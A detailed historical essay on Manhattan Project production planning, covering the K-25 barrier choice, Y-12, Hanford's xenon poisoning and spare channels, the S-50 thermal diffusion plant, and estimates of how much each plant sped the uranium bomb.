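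This order of work made sense if someone was going to find a workable barrier. Foundations, roads, power lines and steel depended very little on which barrier was chosen, though the pumps and tanks depended on guesses about its performance. Kellex settled on its final barrier only in January 1944, and waiting until then to start the power plant would have lost the Army more than seven months. If nobody had found a barrier, the Army would have had an enormous empty building and one of the largest steam power plants in the world, with no process for it to power.

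The schedule divided the plant into sections, and the Army's policy was to run each one as early as possible. Kellex's first full timetable, in August 1943, called for one cell (a small group of stages) by April 1944 and one complete process building by June. These dates gave the builders targets, but even the first cell could not enrich uranium without barriers.

### Cutting off the top

In late summer 1943, still without a workable barrier, Groves scaled back K-25. The plant had been planned to produce fully enriched uranium by itself, but it would now enrich uranium to around 50 percent uranium-235 and send it to Y-12 for final enrichment. Atomic Archive's *Downgrading K-25* explains that this let the designers leave out the upper part of the cascade, the most troublesome section.

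The arithmetic shows how much they could leave out. Reaching 90 percent takes the 1,260-fold increase in the ratio of the two isotopes that Smyth calculated, but reaching 50 percent, where they are equal, takes only a 140-fold one. Each diffusion stage multiplies the ratio by roughly the same small factor, so the number of stages needed depends on the logarithm of the total:

log 140 ÷ log 1,260 ≈ 0.69

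Stopping at 50 percent removes nearly a third of the stages. Those stages would also have handled the most valuable gas, so a leak there would have been the most expensive.

Y-12 was well suited to the final stage of enrichment. Going from 50 to 90 percent uranium-235 means multiplying its ratio to uranium-238 by nine, and an electromagnetic unit could raise the ratio by a large factor in a single pass. The unit could not handle much material, but if the feed was already 50 percent uranium-235, the same number of ions would carry about seventy times as much of it as with natural uranium. The two processes had started out as competitors but now compensated for each other's weaknesses.

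The decision to cut K-25 was accompanied by one to enlarge Y-12. In September 1943 Groves authorized an extension that more than doubled the electromagnetic plant, adding two Alpha buildings and a second Beta building, partly because he had lost confidence in K-25. Neither plant had produced anything yet, and Y-12's first racetrack would not run for several more weeks.

Building the extension to the electromagnetic plant went better than building the original. The designers changed the oval tracks to simpler rectangles. In the first buildings, crews had spent months grinding heavy metal castings to fit inside the magnet coils. For the new buildings, the manufacturer delivered the coils as complete units, already filled with oil and ready to connect. The earlier coils had failed in December 1943, early enough for the builders to apply the new cleaning rules to the extension. The first new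 track started on July 17, 1944, eight months after work on its building began. The original plant had taken eleven months from groundbreaking to a working track.

The extension also competed for workers with the plant it was supposed to help. Stone & Webster had counted on moving workers over as they finished the original buildings, but that work wound down too slowly, and few could move until the early spring of 1944. Until then, the contractor was hiring for two big jobs in the same valley, while K-25, a few miles away, also needed thousands of people.

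### The rival barriers

The gaseous-diffusion plant could not work without a barrier, and by early 1943 the best one available was a nickel barrier named after Edward Norris and Edward Adler. Norris, an interior decorator, had invented a very fine metal mesh for a paint sprayer, and Adler, a chemist, worked with him on adapting the idea. Their barrier was brittle and its quality varied from piece to piece. That April, although the barrier did not yet work, the project hired Houdaille-Hershey, a maker of car parts with experience in plating, to build a factory for it in Decatur, Illinois.

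During 1943 Clarence Johnson, an engineer at Kellex, developed another nickel barrier that combined ideas from several earlier ones. It looked stronger and easier to make consistently than the Norris-Adler barrier, but had been researched much less. In the fall Groves had Kellex and the Columbia laboratory pursue both. This applied Conant's 1942 argument on a smaller scale. Urey, who ran the Columbia work, disliked the decision because he thought dividing the effort would delay the Norris-Adler barrier, which he still considered the quickest way to get the plant running.

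Urey had a reasonable case. Groves could add a second type of plant by hiring a second set of companies, but both barrier designs needed the same few expert chemists, so moving any of them to the new design took them away from the old one.

British scientists who had worked on diffusion reviewed the choice between the Norris-Adler and Johnson barriers around the turn of the year. They thought the Johnson barrier would probably be better eventually, but they doubted Kellex could produce it as soon as it promised. In January 1944 Groves chose the Johnson barrier anyway. He ordered Houdaille-Hershey to strip the Decatur factory of the machinery for the Norris-Adler barrier and re-equip it for the new one.

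The machinery was a total loss, but time mattered much more than money. If Groves had kept the old barrier and it had never become good enough, he would have found out months later, when the rest of K-25 was complete and idle. Urey, however, believed that switching so late meant giving up on K-25 contributing to the war, and afterwards he largely left others to run the diffusion work.

The chosen barrier was difficult to manufacture. At first only about 5 percent of the pieces from Johnson's small production line were acceptable. According to Atomic Archive, Groves responded with a crash program to make so much barrier that even a low share of good pieces would be enough. At a 5 percent success rate, a factory has to make twenty pieces to get one good one. By April 1944 about 45 percent of the barrier from the pilot lines was acceptable, which reduced that number to just over two. This improvement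 raised the output of good barrier as much as running nine times as many production lines at the original 5 percent rate would have.

The shape of the barrier also changed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's summary of *Percival Keith's Interview*, from 1965, identifies the decision to replace flat barriers with tubes as instrumental in finishing the plant. Keith was defending his own company's choices twenty years later, so he may have overstated their importance. But his account suggests that the project arrived at its barrier through a series of design changes, and that the January decision was only the best known of them.

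### Side by side and end to end

Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, and K-25, the gaseous-diffusion plant, both fell behind schedule, but Y-12 could start up one track at a time. When its first track failed in December 1943, the second was ready to start a month later. Each track added to the plant's output as it came on, and a breakdown reduced output only by that track's share.

In a gaseous-diffusion cascade, the gas has to pass through one section after another. Suppose a plant has five sections, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of working by a certain date. If the sections run in parallel, like the racetracks in the electromagnetic plant, the plant's expected capacity on that date is 70 percent of its full capacity, and the chance that no section works is about one in 400. If the plant needs all five sections in a row, the chance that it works is only about one in six.

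The Y-12 tracks shared a design, a contractor and a supplier of coils, so the dirt that stopped the first track could have stopped the others. The K-25 engineers could run a partial cascade, but it would produce only slightly enriched uranium. The number of stages needed rises with the logarithm of the ratio of U-235 to U-238, so the first quarter of a cascade designed for 90 percent would reach only about 4 percent. That was useless for a bomb unless another plant could enrich it further. Once Groves had decided to feed K-25 product into Y-12, a half-built K-25 became useful.

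At Y-12, Groves could spend money on more coils and repair workers because the faults were mostly things that electricians and pipefitters knew how to fix. This approach did not work for the barrier, which every stage of the gaseous-diffusion plant needed. Until somebody had made a good barrier, extra workers had nothing to copy. Groves paid for more research teams, but each one improved the odds without guaranteeing a result. Once the pilot lines were making some good pieces, more money and labor could help again, which is why the crash program made sense in 1944 and would have been a waste a year earlier.

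Y-12's separate tracks were quick to start and easy to repair, but that did not make it the better technology. It needed a very large number of operators, and every increase in output required more tanks and more people. K-25 was nearly useless until the barrier arrived, but then it ran continuously. According to the Department of Energy, it produced far more in the fall of 1945 than its designers had predicted. The United States relied on gaseous diffusion alone for its enrichment during the Cold War.

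### The position in spring 1944

The first four Alpha tracks first ran together in April 1944, four months late. Maintenance was improving, but output was still well below what the planners had expected, and the Beta equipment needed to be redesigned. In Berkeley, Lawrence was working on a new source with thirty beams, compared with two in each original Alpha unit, hoping to get much more output from the same magnets.

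Groves had planned to send half-enriched uranium from K-25 straight to Y-12's Beta tracks. Because the barrier was so late, K-25 now looked likely to deliver only slightly enriched material for some time, and Y-12's Alpha tracks would have to process it first. This feed was still better than natural uranium, but using it meant redesigning and refitting tanks, doors and liners in tracks that the crews had only just managed to get running.

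Neither plant had met its schedule, and the schedules now depended on each other. In May 1944, before K-25 had enriched any uranium, the Army authorized a third Beta building at Y-12 to handle the extra Alpha output it expected once K-25 began supplying enriched feed.

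## Building the plutonium reactors at Hanford, 1943 to 1945

By September 1943, cyclotrons had produced all the plutonium ever made, about four-millionths of a pound. DuPont was already digging foundations in the Washington State desert for reactors that would make a pound a day. Oak Ridge had several ways to enrich uranium, but Hanford had only one kind of reactor, so DuPont's engineers guarded against failure mainly by leaving spare capacity in the design.

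### A reluctant contractor

DuPont gave its own account in a memorandum that month, which the B Reactor Museum Association reproduces in *1943 Memorandum Construction*. In August and September 1942 the Army had borrowed some of the company's chemical engineers for work in Chicago that it would not describe. In October DuPont agreed to help design a plant to recover a product it had not heard of. Its managers learned about plutonium only in November, when a DuPont team spent three days at Compton's laboratory and reported grave difficulties but no obviously fatal ones.

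Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, compared the job to perpetual motion, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. DuPont also feared that critics would call it a war profiteer, as they had after the First World War, and took the work for a fee of one dollar. It signed a preliminary contract on December 21, 1942, nineteen days after Fermi's pile first ran.

That pile had proved easy to control. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a chemist who became DuPont's link to the Chicago physicists, recalled that he had worried about a reactor getting out of hand, so Fermi sat him down at the controls. In three or four minutes, Babcock raised the power to the level he had been given.

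The Chicago pile gave off almost no heat. It first ran at half a watt and later reached 200 watts (Hayes 2017, *Applications of Nuclear Physics*), while DuPont designed each Hanford reactor for 250 million watts. There was too little uranium for many piles, so each one had to run at high power, and the engineers had to find a way to cool it.

### The X-10 semiworks

Chemical companies usually scale up a laboratory process by building plants of increasing size. This is awkward with reactors, because a chain reaction only runs in a pile big enough that few neutrons escape through its surface. DuPont noted that even an experimental pile had to be nearly as big as a production one. Engineers could run a big pile at low power, but they would learn little about what happens at high power.

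DuPont built a pilot plant, which it called a "semiworks", at Oak Ridge, and the University of Chicago ran it. According to the American Nuclear Society, the pile, called X-10, first operated on November 4, 1943, and had its own building for separating plutonium. The pile's planned maximum power was 0.4 percent of one Hanford reactor's. DuPont cooled it with air so that it could be built quickly, whereas the Hanford reactors used water from the Columbia River.

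Excavation for Hanford's first production reactor, called B, began on August 27, 1943, according to The Columbian's *How a small reactor in Eastern WA became the world’s first nuclear*. That was ten weeks before X-10 ran. The Department of Energy (2020) dates construction from October, probably because it does not count the excavation. Either way, DuPont had fixed the main features of the Hanford design before X-10 had produced any operating data. Its engineers admitted in the memorandum that the Hanford plant could not benefit from X-10 in the usual way.

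Tom Gary, who headed DuPont's design division, said in a 1965 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that his staff did all the Hanford design on four guarded floors of one building. They had to turn the physicists' ideas into blueprints fast enough to stay ahead of the construction crews. The Army's history of the design work, in the Department of Energy's collection, covers February 1943 to March 1945. Draftsmen were therefore still finishing drawings after the last of the three wartime reactors started.

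X-10's most important contribution was plutonium. Los Alamos received its first reactor-made samples in April 1944, and they revealed a problem that ruled out the simplest bomb design for plutonium. The samples arrived about five months before B started, early enough for the laboratory to change course. X-10 also gave chemists irradiated uranium to practice on. Until then they had developed the separation process with microscopic quantities in glassware, and nobody knew whether it would work on intensely radioactive material.

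If DuPont had waited until April 1944 to start digging at Hanford, it would have lost more than seven months and still been unprepared for the fault that stopped B Reactor that September.

### What DuPont thought could go wrong

The memorandum lists ways the piles could fail. River water might corrode the thin aluminum jackets around the uranium, or deposits might block the narrow passages the water flowed through. Intense radiation might damage the graphite. As few as 15 failed tubes out of about 1,500 could stop a pile if they were in the worst places. Engineers might be unable to repair a pile once it had run, because it would be radioactive, so a series of small leaks could force them to abandon it for the rest of the war.

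The worst case was a loss of cooling water while the control rods also failed. DuPont's engineers described a steam explosion, burning uranium and a cloud of radioactive smoke that would kill people until it dispersed. They planned two sets of pumps with independent power and put the reactors six or seven miles apart. They acknowledged that spreading out the plant would slow construction and raise its cost.

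The engineers also knew that splitting uranium leaves by-products, some of which absorb neutrons. They could not tell whether running a pile would, overall, speed up the reaction or slow it down. They wrote that the by-products might conceivably "poison" the pile before it had made enough plutonium to be worth recovering.

To guard against poisoning, a pile needed a reserve, meaning a *k* somewhat above 1. Water and aluminum absorb neutrons, so the engineers could increase the reserve by using less of both. But this made the tubes more fragile and the water passages easier to block, so leaks became more likely.

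DuPont had a legal reason to list every danger, because it wanted the government to carry the liability, which the government agreed to do. Still, the list holds up well as engineering. DuPont added that it would normally have run more and longer trials before building at full scale.

The memorandum also records that DuPont first considered piles cooled by helium gas, but rejected them because they were harder to design and build than water-cooled ones. DuPont ruled out heavy water because the supply would grow too slowly. The original plan for four reactors had shrunk to three, named B, D and F, after DuPont compared how soon different numbers of reactors could deliver the plutonium the Army wanted. All three had the same basic design, so a serious flaw in one would probably affect the others.

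### 504 extra channels

In September 1943 DuPont still planned about 1,500 tubes for each reactor, but B Reactor was built with 2,004. The company therefore seems to have added the extra tubes after digging had begun, although the people involved gave different accounts of why.

Babcock said that the total reserve was only about 2 percent and kept shrinking as other engineers added instrument holes and enlarged the safety rods, and as the aluminum tubes came out slightly thicker than planned. Babcock and George Graves, DuPont's assistant technical director, took the problem to the manufacturing managers one Saturday. The blocks for the pile's shield were ready to ship, and the factory had to drill any extra holes before they left. The factory thought this would take about a week. The managers agreed, though they were annoyed with Babcock for some time afterward.

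Popular histories usually credit Graves with the extra tubes. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room* reproduces a comic poem his colleagues wrote about his insistence on having something to spare. But in the museum's *George Graves's Interview*, he warned that legends had grown up around the decision. As he remembered it, DuPont's chief engineer had refused any more changes from Chicago, then had to accept one that added tubes because the reactor might not have run without it. DuPont made the change and insisted on keeping a 10 percent safety factor on top of it.

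*Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, a letter in Physics Today, gives a third version, in which Hood Worthington, another DuPont engineer, specified one-third extra capacity because that was normal practice in chemical engineering. The 504 extra channels are about a third of 1,500. This is compatible with Graves's figure of 10 percent, which referred to *k* rather than the number of channels. The extra channels were in the corners of the pile, where neutrons escape more easily, so they added less to *k* than channels in the middle would have.

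All three versions describe a general reserve, and none of the men claimed to have foreseen the particular by-product that would use it up. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist working with DuPont, had come closest. He calculated how strongly a single by-product would have to absorb neutrons to stop the reactor. Physicists measure this in barns, a unit for the target area a nucleus presents to a neutron. Wheeler's limit was about 150,000 barns and the strongest absorber then known measured about 50,000, so it was reasonable to think the reactor was safe.

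Wheeler and Babcock also went to Oak Ridge to look for poisoning in X-10. They wanted to know how its reserve changed as it started up and shut down, but the operators had not calibrated their instruments for such small changes. Babcock could have insisted on better measurements but decided against it because he needed the operators' cooperation. In 1986 he still did not know whether he had been right.

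### The reactor that went dead

Fermi put the first fuel into B Reactor on September 13, 1944. By the evening of September 26 the operators had loaded 1,500 channels, the number in the earlier design, and the chain reaction sustained itself, according to Potter's account of the start-up. They raised the power, but within hours it began to fall, and the reaction stopped. "The reactor went dead, just plain dead!" the physicist Leona Woods Marshall recalled, as quoted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*.

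The newspaper dates the shutdown to September 27, while the Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations* gives September 28. Potter's account fits the earlier date better. The reactor later restarted by itself.

The reactor's recovery suggested a radioactive by-product, which could build up, stop the reaction and then decay. A leak or a damaged tube would not have repaired itself. Wheeler chose three pairs of by-products, each with a parent that decayed into a strong neutron absorber, and split the staff into teams to calculate how each pair would behave. Babcock's team had the right pair, but he admitted that they were slow, and Wheeler finished their calculation in about fifteen minutes. The resulting curve matched the reactor's loss of power. The absorber was xenon-135. Babcock put its neutron cross section at about 3.5 million barns, seventy times the largest then known and more than twenty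 times Wheeler's limit.

Fission produces iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 over several hours. Xenon-135 then either decays, with a half-life of about nine hours, or absorbs a neutron and becomes an isotope that doesn't hinder the reaction. Higher power produces more iodine and therefore more xenon. The operators can make up for the lost neutrons by pulling out control rods, but if xenon keeps building up after all the rods are out, the reaction stops. The xenon then gradually decays and the reactor can start again, but if the operators return it to the same power, the xenon builds up and stops it again.

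X-10 had run at such low power that xenon absorbed a much smaller share of its neutrons. A more careful experiment might have detected the effect, as Wheeler and Babcock had hoped, but it would not have been obvious in normal operation.

DuPont could now use the spare channels, but crews first had to load them with uranium and connect them to the cooling water. The B reactor did not run with all 2,004 channels until December 28. According to the Physics Today letter, the reactor's power became steady at about 1,950 channels. If that is right, the reactor needed nearly nine-tenths of the spare channels, and a margin of a quarter, for a total of 1,875 channels, would have been too small.

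### The first plutonium

The second reactor, D, started in December 1944 and the third, F, in February 1945. B reached full power in February 1945, according to the Hanford Site's *B Reactor*. Xenon had therefore delayed B's full-power operation by roughly four months, even with the spare channels.

The irradiated uranium went by rail to the separation plants, where operators dissolved it behind thick concrete and extracted the plutonium by remote control. DuPont built three of these plants during the war, and T Plant ran first, according to the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business' *Hanford T Plant*. A second followed in the spring of 1945. The third separated no plutonium during the war, so DuPont had built more separation capacity than it needed.

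Gosling writes that operators removed the first irradiated fuel from B Reactor on Christmas Day and stored it for several weeks. Potter writes that the first official shipment went through processing on December 26. Fuel removed on Christmas Day was far too radioactive to process the next day, so the shipment must have been different fuel, which operators had probably removed earlier. DuPont handed the first small batch of plutonium to the Army on February 5, 1945, and it went to Los Alamos.

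The first batch of plutonium arrived nineteen weeks after the B reactor started. In the memorandum, DuPont had allowed about three months for fuel to stay in the reactor and two more for its radioactivity to fall. On that schedule, chemists would not yet have started extracting the plutonium. The operators must have shortened at least one of these waits for the first batch. Extra builders could not have shortened the waits, because they depended on nuclear reactions and radioactive decay.

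### Margin or a second design

Spare channels help if the chosen design works less well than expected, while a second type of reactor helps if the first does not work at all.

At Hanford the margin of extra channels saved more time. In Babcock's account, adding them delayed the shield blocks by about a week. The three reactors had 1,512 extra channels in total, as many as in one complete pile of the original design, but these did not require another shield, building or water plant. DuPont had to drill the holes in advance, but it could wait to commit scarce uranium to them until it knew they were needed.

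How much time this saved depends on how B would have run without the extra channels. Graves thought it would not have run at all. Babcock thought it would have run at 100 to 200 million watts instead of the planned 250 million, which is more plausible physically because a reactor produces less xenon at lower power. If the three reactors needed five months at full power to make enough plutonium for the first bombs, they would have needed about six months at 200 million watts each and twelve and a half at 100 million. By these estimates, the extra channels saved between one month and more than seven, and a delay at the upper end of that range would have ruled out a plutonium bomb in the summer of 1945.

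A helium-cooled reactor would have offered little protection against xenon, which forms wherever uranium splits, whatever the coolant. If each design had a 40 percent chance of failing, including a 30 percent chance of a fault that would affect both, building the second design would still leave about a 31 percent chance that both fail. Adding enough margin to one design to cover half of its possible faults would reduce its chance of failure to 20 percent and cost far less.

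A heavy-water reactor would have been a better second design, since it could have had more neutrons to spare for xenon. The project kept this option open. Babcock, who had helped plan a heavy-water plant, recalled that the plant took slightly over a year to start producing and another year to make about thirty tons. DuPont would then have needed a reactor to put the heavy water in. Keeping the option open was a reasonable precaution in 1942, when nobody had run a graphite pile, but it could not have rescued Hanford in time once B Reactor had stopped.

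The spare channels would not have helped with most of the other dangers in the memorandum. Graves had a small test rig built at Hanford to check for corrosion, using real tubes, uranium slugs and river water. The tests showed no corrosion, but the slugs rattled in the flow, so engineers added a third supporting rib inside the tube, which stopped the rattling. The rig tested one part of the reactor cheaply, without a complete pilot plant. The graphite was harder to test in advance because no existing reactor was intense enough. It expanded, stretched the cooling tubes and tilted the shield, according to the operating volume of the Army's history, which the Department of Energy published. All three reactors had graphite cores, and more channels would not have made the graphite more stable.

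## The late thermal-diffusion plant and the joining of the three processes, 1944 to 1945

In mid-1944 the Manhattan Project was spending $100 million a month and could not count on having enough material for a single bomb. According to the Department of Energy, Y-12 kept breaking down, the barrier problem still threatened to make K-25 useless, and DuPont had not finished the first Hanford reactor. Officials also worried that the reactor would not have enough uranium slugs.

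Then Los Alamos found that its gun design, which fired one piece of material into another, would not work with plutonium. The laboratory had put most of its effort into a plutonium gun, because once that worked, a uranium version would need only minor changes. Atoms in the April samples from X-10 split on their own five times as often as those in plutonium from cyclotrons. The neutrons they released would start the chain reaction before the two pieces had come together, and the bomb would fizzle. The physicists kept measuring until July and got the same result.

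Oppenheimer then reorganized Los Alamos in two weeks around implosion, a backup design that uses explosives to compress the plutonium. In a letter of July 18, quoted by Lenfle, he told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to restart the plutonium gun program without losing more than a month. This was a small precaution in case the measurements were wrong.

Uranium was now the only material for which Los Alamos had a bomb design it trusted, and Oak Ridge was making very little of it. Groves nevertheless told General Marshall in August 1944 that a bomb would be ready by August 1, 1945. Only the most optimistic people in the project would have agreed, but his date was correct to within a week.

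### The Navy process again

The project had already examined thermal diffusion and turned it down. In January 1943 members of the S-1 Executive Committee visited the Navy's pilot plant in Washington and worked out what it would take to produce a kilogram a day of uranium enriched to 90 percent. A plant of that capacity would take 18 months to build, and the lighter isotope would need another 600 days to work its way up through the columns, so there would be no product before 1946.

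Groves gave a different reason in his memoir, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025). He wrote that the process needed far too much steam to work alone and would cost at least $2 billion by a rough estimate. The 1943 reviewers had expected to spend about $75 million before the first product. Those figures can hardly be for the same plant, but the 600 days would have ruled it out at either price.

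Both objections applied to a plant that did all of the enrichment. Eger Murphree, a committee member, suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich uranium only up to 10 percent, in place of the lower stages of K-25, but the committee rejected the idea.

Oppenheimer returned to the idea of using thermal diffusion for partial enrichment in early 1944, when he heard that the Navy was building a larger pilot plant at the Philadelphia Navy Yard. The Navy meant to connect the plant's columns in stages to make a tiny amount of uranium enriched to 6 percent. Oppenheimer saw that the columns, run in parallel, could make kilograms a day of uranium enriched to about 1 percent. This uranium was useless for a bomb, but Y-12 could use it as feed. He told Groves that the enriched feed could raise Y-12's output by 30 or 40 percent, many months before K-25 could help.

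Oppenheimer made this suggestion in a letter to Groves dated April 28, 1944, not in June as Lenfle says. On May 31 Groves appointed a committee to look into it. The committee visited Philadelphia the next day and reported that Oppenheimer was right in principle but too optimistic about the amounts. Even an enlarged pilot plant could not feed Y-12, so the committee recommended a full-scale plant, which Groves approved on June 24.

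### Twenty-one copies of an unfinished plant

Groves gave the contract for the new plant, S-50, to the H. K. Ferguson Company of Cleveland, which had a record of finishing on time. The company would build 21 copies of the Philadelphia unit, which the Navy called a rack. Groves and his staff collected the blueprints on June 26, but the Navy did not finish the original until July, so the Army was copying a unit that nobody had operated. The process itself was not in doubt, because a smaller Navy plant had run without interruption for two weeks in 1942.

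The apparatus was simple enough to make this a sensible risk. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson described it as "three concentric pipes", with heat in the middle and cooling on the outside. The columns still had to be made very precisely, and only two of the 23 companies the project approached agreed to make them.

S-50 also needed a great deal of steam, and the K-25 power plant had some to spare because K-25 itself was not ready. (Lenfle writes that S-50 relied on the power plant for electricity.) Kellex's early start on the power plant helped a process that had not been in the plan. Ferguson could not have built both S-50 and a large steam plant in a few months. The Army approved separate boilers for S-50 in February 1945, and they began operating in July.

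Groves's advisers thought construction would take six months, but he gave Ferguson four months and wanted the plant to start operating in 75 days. Lenfle instead gives the deadline as 90 days for all 21 racks. Groves told the Military Policy Committee that the plant would be operating by January 1, 1945.

| | Promised or requested | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First rack starts | 75 days | September 16, 1944, 69 days after ground-breaking |
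| All racks installed | 90 days to four months | January 1945, about six months |
| Whole plant operating | January 1, 1945 | March 1945 |
| Product | 50 kg a day at 0.9 to 3.0 percent | about 190 kg a day at just under 0.9 percent, in June 1945 |

Ferguson met the first target by starting one rack, but the plant's entire output for October was 10.5 pounds, about half of what a single rack was supposed to make in a day. Pipes leaked, and crews spent months welding them. The advisers' six months was a good estimate of construction time, but the plant took several more months to reach full output. In June 1945 it made 12,730 pounds, almost exactly what 21 racks should produce in 30 days at 20 pounds per rack per day.

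The hurry also led to two deaths. On September 2, 1944, a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride exploded at the Philadelphia plant, where operators for S-50 were training. The blast broke nearby steam pipes, and the steam reacted with the chemical to form hydrofluoric acid. Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs died, and others were injured. Investigators found that the cylinder was nickel-lined steel and should have been solid nickel, which was unavailable because the Army had taken the supply. Groves stopped the training there, and Abelson moved to Oak Ridge with 15 of his staff to continue it. When crews tried to start the first rack two weeks after the explosion, steam escaped with a loud noise. The manager would normally have shut the rack down, but he kept it running because of the schedule.

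### Feeding one plant with another

In series operation, the output of one plant is the feed for the next. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, S-50 raised the uranium-235 concentration to as much as 0.9 percent. K-25 then raised it to 1.1, 7 or 23 percent, depending on how much of the plant was running, and Y-12 did the final enrichment, to as much as 90 percent.

The gain from S-50 looks tiny, but even slightly richer feed let Y-12's beams carry noticeably more uranium-235:

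0.9 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.27

S-50's product contained between 0.85 and 0.89 percent uranium-235, which is 20 to 25 percent more than natural uranium contains. If Y-12 processed the same weight of this feed and caught the same share of the uranium-235, it would collect 20 to 25 percent more. With feed at 0.9 percent, the gain would be about 27 percent.

| Feed entering Y-12 | Uranium processed per kg of uranium-235 in it | Gain over natural uranium |
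|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.71 percent | 141 kg | – |
| 0.9 percent | 111 kg | 1.27 times |
| 1.1 percent | 91 kg | 1.5 times |
| 7 percent | 14 kg | 10 times |
| 23 percent | 4.3 kg | 32 times |

Smyth's 1945 report has a more generous example. Smyth wrote that an electromagnetic unit making one gram a day of 40 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium could make two grams a day of 80 percent from feed twice as rich. That is four times as much uranium-235 (1.6 grams against 0.4) from feed containing only twice as much. Counting atoms, the output would only double, to 0.8 grams. The product would still be purer, because the stray uranium-238 in the collector would stay about the same, but it would be only about 57 percent uranium-235.

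The three plants did not start up together, so the best way to connect them kept changing. A production committee at Oak Ridge prepared several combinations because nobody yet knew how K-25 would perform. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, coordinated the feed schedule. At first S-50's product went straight to Y-12, and so did K-25's when it began producing early in 1945. In February the committee predicted that the best order would be S-50, then K-25, then Y-12. K-25's output of enriched uranium confirmed this in April, when it reached the level the committee had wanted.

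Putting S-50 before K-25 made sense because Y-12 gained much more from K-25's product than from S-50's. Once K-25 could deliver uranium enriched to 7 percent, feeding S-50's 0.9 percent product directly to Y-12 wasted Y-12's capacity. That product was more useful at the bottom of K-25, where it replaced natural uranium.

According to the Army's history of K-25's operation, published by the Department of Energy, the designers at first meant each process to be able to succeed alone, though the National Park Service writes that the three plants were designed to work together. The 1943 cut to K-25 (to a product of 36 percent uranium-235, by this account) was only a first step toward combining the processes. In January 1945 the Army told the designers to proceed with extra sections that would take K-25 to about 85 percent. It cancelled them on March 16 after deciding that K-25 and Y-12 would succeed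 sooner together than separately.

By then Los Alamos was receiving enough enriched uranium for its experiments. Y-12's nine Alpha and four Beta tracks still produced less than they were designed to, but they broke down less often because Tennessee Eastman had improved the maintenance and the chemistry. K-25 reached full operation only on August 15, 1945, nine days after the Hiroshima bomb. From August to October the plants together produced an average of about 2.46 kilograms of uranium-235 a day.

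### When the uranium would have been ready

A rough estimate of how much later the Hiroshima bomb's uranium would have been ready without each plant requires a completion date and a growth rate. This estimate assumes that Oak Ridge had made enough by July 20, 1945, about two and a half weeks before the bomb was used. Y-12 averaged about 0.57 grams of uranium-235 a day in its first weeks of useful work in early 1944. The 2.46 kilograms a day in the fall of 1945 was about 4,300 times as much, which is twelve doublings in 19 months, or one every seven weeks. Because growth was certainly uneven and the early figure is for Alpha product that still needed further enrichment, the estimate should also be tried with a doubling time of 14 weeks.

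If output doubles every *T* weeks, cutting it by a constant factor *f* throughout delays the finishing date by

delay = *T* × log₂ *f*

For S-50, the largest possible *f* is 1.27, which assumes its product was the feed from the start. The delay would then be 17 days with a doubling time of seven weeks and 34 days with one of 14 weeks.

The real delay would have been shorter than these upper limits. S-50 made 56,504 pounds in total. If July and August matched June, it had made only about 30,000 pounds by the end of June, and later product could hardly have passed through two more plants in time for the bomb. According to a published estimate, S-50 saved about one week. With output doubling every seven weeks, a week's gain corresponds to about a tenth more output, which is plausible for a plant that didn't run properly until June.

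K-25's effect is harder to estimate because its product grew richer over the spring. The estimates here assume that K-25 made no difference before April 1, and that without it Y-12 would have stayed at its April 1 rate. If Oak Ridge's output was doubling every seven weeks, it had made only about a fifth of the bomb's uranium by April 1, and the rest would have taken another 264 days. If output was doubling every 14 weeks, it had made nearly half, and the rest would have taken 166 days. If S-50 had still been available without K-25, its feed might have sped up Y-12 by 27 percent from June.

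| Plants missing | Ready, with seven-week doubling | Ready, with 14-week doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | July 20, 1945 | July 20, 1945 |
| S-50 (upper limit) | August 6 | August 23 |
| K-25 | early November | late August |
| S-50 and K-25 | late December | mid-September |
| Y-12 | 1946 | 1946 |

Faster growth gives later dates in the K-25 rows because it means less of the work was done before April. The dates are probably too late, since Y-12 was still improving for reasons unrelated to K-25. The row for K-25 alone also assumes that its power plant existed. If the Army had never started K-25, S-50 would have had no steam, and the next row would apply.

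Losing Y-12 would have been the worst case. K-25 could not make bomb material by itself in 1945, because the Army had left out its upper sections. If the January 1945 order for those sections had stood, they might have been running around the end of the year. K-27, an extension that copied part of K-25 and so needed little new design, took eight and a half months from authorization to processing uranium. The Army, working at a peacetime pace, raised enrichment at K-25 and K-27 to 60 percent in July 1946 and above 93 percent that November. So without Y-12, the uranium would have been ready at some point in 1946. If Y-12 had failed early, in 1943, Groves would presumably have kept K-25's upper sections, and the date might have been somewhat earlier.

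### Did combining the plants save the uranium bomb?

Lenfle argues that using thermal diffusion, and later gaseous diffusion, to feed Y-12 "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb". In his account, the processes were competitors until mid-1944, and the project's leaders learned from the crisis to combine them.

He is right that no single plant could have supplied a bomb by August 1945. S-50 could not enrich uranium past 1 percent, K-25 had no upper sections, and Y-12 would have needed until at least September if fed only natural uranium. But "saved" is too strong, because Y-12 alone would probably still have produced enough for a bomb by the end of 1945. When Groves planned K-27 and a fourth Beta building in the spring of 1945, he wanted them by February 1946 because many people expected the war against Japan to last until that summer. By that standard, a uranium bomb in December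 1945 would have been late but still useful.

His claim also gives S-50 too much credit. Most of the gain came from joining K-25 to Y-12, which Groves had planned in 1943, before the crisis, when he cancelled K-25's upper stages. The new idea in 1944 was to add a third process at the low-enrichment end, which saved about a week. The National Park Service's *S-50 Liquid Thermal Diffusion Plant* calls the plant's role "smaller but important", though "smaller" is better supported than "important".

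The Army shut S-50 down in September 1945 because it was less efficient than K-25. Groves wrote in his memoir that if he had recognized thermal diffusion's possibilities, he would have started much sooner and made the plant "much bigger and better", and that this would have had an appreciable effect on output in June and July 1945.

Starting S-50 earlier would not, by itself, have saved much time. Even if Groves had accepted Murphree's suggestion in 1943, S-50 would have had to wait for its own boilers or for steam from K-25, which Kellex did not plan to have until about March 1944. Supplying Y-12 from the start with uranium enriched to 0.9 percent uranium-235 would have saved at most 17 days, assuming Y-12's output doubled every seven weeks.

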